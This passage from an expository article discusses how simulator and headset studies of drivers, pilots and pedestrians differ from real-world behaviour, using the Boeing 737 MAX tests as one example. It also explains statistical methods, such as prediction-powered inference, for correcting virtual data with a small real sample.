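An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Fatigue, sleepiness, and performance in simulated versus real driving conditions* (2005), Philip, Sagaspe and colleagues had 12 young men drive on a French highway and in a simulator after either eight hours of sleep or two. Lack of sleep made them cross the lane markings more often in both settings, but the effect was larger in the simulator.

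This matters because many warning systems infer drowsiness from steering or lane position. Suppose a system warns drivers when the standard deviation of their lane position exceeds 30 centimeters. The figures below are invented and based on a normal distribution of this measure among drowsy drivers.

| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Average among drowsy drivers | 35 cm | 27 cm |
| Spread between drivers | 8 cm | 8 cm |
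| Drowsy drivers who get a warning | 73% | 35% |

The system would detect most drowsy drivers in the simulator but miss most of them on the road. A system that tracks the driver's eyes might transfer better, since people's eyelids droop in both places, but drivers as a group would still be sleepier in the simulator than on the road.

False alarms are a separate problem. Sensitivity is the share of drowsy drivers who get a warning, so a system that sounded all the time would have perfect sensitivity. Its false alarms would show up in its specificity, the share of alert drivers who get no warning. GlobalAutoRegs reports that CLEPA, an association of car-parts suppliers, has told a UN working group on drowsiness warnings that a measure of specificity is unnecessary and that the current thresholds should stay. Adding a specificity measure would favor testing on real roads, where alert drivers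 also drift, change lanes and adjust the radio, and where drivers who get too many false alarms will stop paying attention to the warnings.

### Pilot responses and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has stricter simulator standards than road traffic, yet the approval process for the Boeing 737 MAX still failed to catch a false assumption about how humans would respond. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so a system called MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

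Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem, pull back on the controls, and use the trim switches or a standard procedure to stop the unwanted movement. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less rigorous analysis.

Boeing checked this assumption with pilots in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined those tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing made the simulated tail move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots felt heavier controls, saw the trim wheel turning and noticed the nose dropping. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement.

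In the real airplanes, the same sensor fault set off several other alerts. The control column shook noisily to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the pilots saw messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each alert suggested a different problem, and some called for a different procedure. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while struggling to control the airplane.

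The Board looked at both fatal flights and at an earlier flight of the Indonesian airplane, whose crew faced the same fault and landed safely. The crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The Board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots. It recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration require manufacturers to account for all the alerts from a failure, and that the agency develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses.

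Boeing also had a warning from a simulator test in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation, according to a 2020 report by the staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance at the time assumed a response within about four seconds.

The crashes had other causes too, including a design that relied on a single sensor and pilots' lack of information about MCAS. A higher-fidelity simulator, with a sharper picture or more realistic motion, would not have helped. Boeing had left the alerts, the most confusing part of the emergency, out of the test, although a simulator could have reproduced them.

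Take-over experiments can have the same flaw. A typical one presents a single clear alarm and an obvious obstacle, but a real sensor failure might also disable the speed display, trigger a collision warning and make the car brake unexpectedly. A driver who can respond to the alarm in 3 seconds may need much longer to understand what else is happening.

Regulation 157 avoids part of this problem. The approval authority has to create a fault in at least one component and check how the lane keeping system reacts, including what information it gives the driver. Creating the fault in the component itself should produce every alert that the fault would cause on the road, which Boeing's tests did not do. But the paragraph that requires this check doesn't specify who should be in the driver's seat, and an engineer who knows which component has failed will find the alerts much less confusing than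 a surprised owner would.

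## Correcting virtual data with a small real sample

No simulator can supply real danger, but researchers can measure how far virtual and real behavior differ in a few people and use the result to correct the rest of the virtual data. Economists have long faced a similar problem with surveys about hypothetical purchases. According to a 2021 review, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, they commonly combine the survey answers with records of real choices to reduce the bias.

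### Adding a constant or fitting a line

The simplest correction adds the same number to every virtual measurement. In the earlier example of pedestrians in dry weather and rain, simulator A gave gaps that were 1 second too short in both conditions, so adding 1 second recovers both street values. Simulator B gave 4.0 seconds when the street value was 5.0, and 4.4 when it was 6.0. No constant fixes both, but a line does:

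real = 2.5 × virtual − 5

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so researchers would need a third condition, such as snow, to test it. The line's steep slope also turns an error of 0.1 seconds in the virtual average into an error of 0.25 seconds in the corrected one.

In an experiment in Greece, researchers derived corrections of this kind for driving. They compared 12 learners, 12 new drivers and 12 experienced drivers in a simulator and in an instrumented car in real traffic. If the simulator's values were within 15 percent of the road values for at least three-quarters of a group, the researchers accepted them without correction. Otherwise, if most of the group differed in the same direction, the researchers added the average difference to the simulator's values and checked again. The table gives the resulting corrections in km/h.

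| | Learners | New drivers | Experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed, highway | None needed | −5 | None needed |
| Top speed, rural road | −3.5 | None worked | None worked |
| Top speed, city | None needed | −5 | None needed |
| Average speed, highway | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Average speed, rural road | −3 | −4 | None worked |
| Average speed, city | None needed | −1.5 | None worked |
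| Lane position, highway | None worked | None worked | None worked |

People drove faster in the simulator wherever a correction was necessary. Lane position couldn't be corrected with a single constant, partly because drivers seemed to fall into two groups when there was no car to follow. Some kept a similar position in both settings, while others drove quite differently in the simulator.

These corrections are too uncertain to use elsewhere. If the difference between simulator and road speeds had a standard deviation of 6 km/h among drivers, a sample of 12 would give a 95 percent interval of about ±4 km/h, so a correction of −5 could be anywhere from about −9 to −1. The standard for "none needed" is also lenient, because 15 percent of a top speed of 100 km/h is 15 km/h, three times the largest correction in the table. The researchers also checked each correction on the same drivers whose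 data they had used to calculate it. They decided against fitting sloped lines or curves because the results would have depended too heavily on which 12 people took part.

### When a result can be carried to another setting

A correction from one road is useful only if it also holds on others. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when researchers can apply an effect found in an experiment to a setting where they can only observe people. They call this transportability. Their method starts with a diagram of what causes what. The researcher marks every variable whose causes might differ between the two settings and assumes that the unmarked variables work the same way in both.

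Age is a difference that researchers can handle. Suppose that a car's external display makes people under 65 decide to cross 1.0 second earlier, and older people 0.4 seconds earlier. If 90 percent of the participants in an experiment are under 65, the average effect is 0.94 seconds. At a crosswalk where only 60 percent are under 65, it should be

0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 seconds

This calculation requires the ages of people in both places and assumes that the display affects people of the same age equally in both.

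Reweighting by a stand-in for age may not work. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose organizers recorded language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language sooner, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The figures on language skill look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know why language skill differs between the cities.

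If cars with displays are more common in one district than another, that difference alone doesn't prevent transfer, because the experimenter decided who would encounter a display.

The absence of danger is much harder to correct for, because it may directly change the decision to cross. Reweighting can't help, since nobody in the headset group faces real danger and so there are no results from such people to give more weight to.

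Virtual data could still predict real crossings if the headset changed only people's estimates of how soon a car will arrive. Researchers could safely measure those estimates on a real street, then combine them with data on how people in headsets act on each estimate. But this assumes that someone who thinks a car is 4 seconds away acts the same whether or not it can hit them. Because that assumption is in doubt, researchers usually need some real crossing decisions as well.

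### Combining a few real measurements with many virtual ones

Take *n* people who do a task both on a street and in a headset, and *k* others from the same population who do it only in the headset. The combined estimate of average street behavior is

estimate = street mean of the *n* + *b* × (headset mean of the *k* − headset mean of the *n*)

The part in parentheses shows whether the people tested on the street were unusual. Suppose 30 people need an average gap of 5.3 seconds on the street and 4.4 seconds in the headset, and 1,000 others need an average of 4.1 seconds in the headset. The 30 seem more cautious than most people. If *b* is 0.6, the estimate is 5.3 + 0.6 × (4.1 − 4.4), or 5.12 seconds.

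The difference between headset and street behavior doesn't bias this estimate. If the headset makes everyone accept traffic gaps that are a second too short, it lowers both headset means by a second and leaves the difference between them unchanged. More generally, if people are chosen at random to go to the street, the two headset means are equal on average, so the adjustment averages zero for any fixed *b*.

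The benefit is a smaller chance error. Let σ_Y and σ_V be the standard deviations of street and headset behavior, and let *C* be their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. When *k* is very large, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2bC + b²σ_V²) / n

This is smallest when *b* = *C*/σ_V². Since the correlation ρ is *C*/(σ_Y σ_V), putting that value of *b* into the formula gives

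(σ_Y² / n) × (1 − ρ²)

The street measurements alone have a variance of σ_Y²/*n*, so the virtual data reduce it by a share equal to the squared correlation.

| Correlation between street and headset | Reduction in variance | Reduction in width of the interval | Street participants needed to match 100 without virtual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 99 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 75 |
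| 0.8 | 64% | 40% | 36 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 19 |

A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of street participants needed by only 9 percent, however many people are tested in virtual reality. The correlations described earlier between drivers' overall simulator and road scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, which would reduce the variance by 0.3 to 19 percent. Averaging several virtual trials per person, as Aksan and colleagues did, would help.

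The virtual group doesn't have to be very large. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if *n* people do both tasks and *k* more do only the virtual one, the variance falls by ρ² × *k*/(*n* + *k*), where ρ is the correlation between virtual and real results. With 30 people doing both tasks and a correlation of 0.8, adding 30 virtual-only participants reduces the variance by 32 percent, adding 300 reduces it by 58 percent, and adding 1,000 reduces it by 62 percent.

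### Why the same people must do both tasks

Most of the street-crossing comparisons described earlier, including those on the Munich test track and at the Virginia crosswalk, used separate groups for the virtual and real settings. Such studies can estimate the average gap in behavior, but not the correlation between people's virtual and real behavior. In the earlier example of four people whose order reversed in the headset, that correlation is −1, but separate groups would produce the same averages and spreads if it were 1.

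Economists have the same difficulty. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses people's hypothetical choices to help estimate what causes their actual ones. When the two kinds of choice come from unmatched data sets, the method gives only a range that must contain the effect.

Researchers who studied different people in each setting can still combine the models fitted to each group. In *Bridging Models and Modalities*, Yan and Krueger (2026) fitted one model to 40 ride-hailing drivers in a laboratory and another to 152 drivers interviewed on the street. Both groups chose between electric and conventional vehicles. Yan and Krueger averaged the two models' predictions, using the weights that best predicted choices in a specified target setting, and tested the combined predictions on drivers they had set aside. Combining the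 models helped most when the target included both settings. All the choices were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts real behavior.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that when each person experiences both conditions, the usefulness of virtual data for comparing them depends on the correlation between the real change and the virtual change. Cautious people may wait for long gaps both on the street and in a headset, which produces a high correlation in each condition. But if the people who respond most to a display in the headset aren't those who respond most on the street, the virtual data will do little to improve the estimate of the display's effect.

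### The price of estimating the multiplier

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference when the plentiful data are a computer's predictions. In one application, people classify a few galaxies from photographs, a program classifies all of them, and researchers use the human answers to correct the program's average. *PPI++* (2023) introduced an adjustable multiplier, which corresponds to *b*. Setting it to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The underlying idea is older. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace it to survey sampling and to control variates, a technique for making simulations more precise.

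In practice, researchers have to estimate the best multiplier from the same few people. Mani and colleagues calculated what this costs. For normally distributed data and a very large virtual group, the combined estimate beats the street measurements alone only if the correlation exceeds

1 / √(n − 2)

The threshold is 0.32 with 12 people in both settings, as in each of the Greek groups. It falls to 0.19 with 30 people and 0.10 with 100. At a correlation of 0.3, a sample of 30 reduces the variance by about 5 percent instead of 9, and a sample of 12 increases it by about 1 percent.

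The usual formula for the confidence interval leaves out this loss of precision because it treats the estimated multiplier as exact. When Mani and colleagues tested it on protein data with 20 real measurements, the intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than they should. A safer procedure estimates the multiplier from half of the people, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This procedure needs a somewhat higher correlation to be worthwhile, at least 0.28 for 30 people.

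If 30 people each cross 20 times, the 600 crossings are not independent measurements, because each person contributed 20 of them. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to clustered data, and each person's crossings would form one cluster.

### Evidence from robots

Engineers have begun using these methods to test robots because real trials are slow and simulators are imperfect. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and repeated the trials in simulation. They based each estimate on 60 paired results plus hundreds of extra simulations.

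| Control program and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Program trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Program trained on several objects, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same program, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

The savings are smaller than the squared correlations would suggest, partly because Badithela and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 1 and used intervals guaranteed to work for small samples. If real and virtual results have equal spreads, a multiplier of 1 helps only when the correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, it would increase the variance by 40 percent.

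The last two rows also show that a correlation depends on the situations tested as well as on the simulator. Removing one difficult position left mostly successes, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. A headset study that mixes very easy and very hard crossings could likewise report a high correlation that disappears among crossings of similar difficulty.

Luo and colleagues had better results with an automated car. They paired 138 real events at intersections with simulated reconstructions and added 781 more simulated events. For the average closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated values was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83 percent. Real driving alone would have required 807 events for the same precision. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3 percent.

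Headset studies are unlikely to reach correlations as high as those for the car. In the car tests, each simulated event reproduced a recorded scene and used the same driving software, so the simulation included much of what determined the real distance. A pedestrian does not behave identically twice, even on the same street. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), which extends the method from testing a program to training it, resets the simulator to each recorded real situation and repeats the same action, but an experimenter cannot return a person to an earlier state.

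The real cases should also be a random sample of all the cases of interest, as they are in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same estimator to robots that handle objects. If only confident people agree to the street test, the corrected average will still describe people more confident than most.

### Where correction fails

Researchers can't extend a correction to a design untested on the street if virtual reality may change the ranking of designs, as it may have done with braking and displays at Alcalá. The combined estimate remains unbiased for a design that some people have tried on a street. But a manufacturer usually wants to use the headset for the next ten designs, which no one has tried there, and it would have to assume that the old correction still applies.

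Rare events cause a different failure. Suppose one street crossing in 500 leads to a near-collision. A real sample of 300 crossings would contain none about 55 percent of the time. Every street measurement would then be zero, so the covariance and the multiplier would be zero too, and the combined estimate of the near-collision rate would be zero even if the virtual data contained thousands of near-collisions. Yet 300 crossings without a near-collision are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. Luo and colleagues state that their method covers averages and would need to be extended to cover the worst outcomes.

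People may also change as automated vehicles become familiar. A correction measured on pedestrians who have never encountered one could be wrong a few years later, once pedestrians have learned that the cars nearly always stop. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a similar problem in medicine, where a population changes between two studies in the same place. Researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies start selling products that lower it, and the link between a treatment and people's cholesterol levels changes. The old results are still usable if people with the same cholesterol level respond to the treatment as before, because researchers then need to measure only the new levels.

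By analogy, researchers could measure how much pedestrians trust automated cars each year and reweight the old results. This would fail if people with the same level of trust began to act differently, for example because they had learned that stepping out makes the cars stop. The researchers would then need a new street sample.

### A design for a validation study

Suppose a city wants to use headsets to find out how long a gap pedestrians need when cars travel at 30 and at 50 km/h. The researchers recruit 1,000 people who use three existing crosswalks and build a virtual copy of each crosswalk. They randomly choose 150 of them, 50 per crosswalk, to do the task on the street as well. Participants step forward instead of crossing, as on the Munich test track. The gaps and speeds are the same in both settings.

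The researchers randomly assign half of the 150 to start on the street and half to start in the headset. Practice in one setting may affect behavior in the other, so the headset results of people who started on the street may not be comparable with those of the 850 who never went there. The researchers can estimate this effect by comparing the two halves, and subtract it before they calculate the combined estimate. The subtraction assumes that practice shifts everyone's behavior by about the same amount.

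Before collecting data, the researchers publish the correction method and a margin for an equivalence test. A margin of 0.3 seconds might be reasonable, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 meters in that time. They set a separate margin for each speed, because averaging over the two speeds could hide errors in opposite directions.

The researchers then test 150 local people in a virtual copy of a fourth crosswalk, which they did not use to make the correction. They apply the correction and publish the predicted street average before testing the same people on the street. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 1 second in each setting, the correlation is 0.6 and the correction is a constant, the 90 percent interval for the prediction error is about ±0.17 seconds. The prediction therefore has to be within 0.13 seconds of the street average to pass. A perfectly accurate correction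 would pass about 80 percent of the time at each speed.

The fourth site should differ from the others in ways that matter to the city, such as the width of the road or the age of the people who use it. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) examined transfer between more distant places, using headset recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. It had no street recordings, so it tested whether a model transfers between countries but could not test whether a model built on headset data works on a real road.

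Participants at the fourth crosswalk will still know that someone is watching them. Filming ordinary pedestrians there in the weeks before the experiment would show which gaps they accept and reject when nobody has given them a task. The researchers can compare those choices with the staged results to estimate how much error remains after a correction based on volunteers.

If the prediction falls outside the margin, the researchers can use the new data to improve the correction, but they will need a fifth crosswalk to test the revised version.
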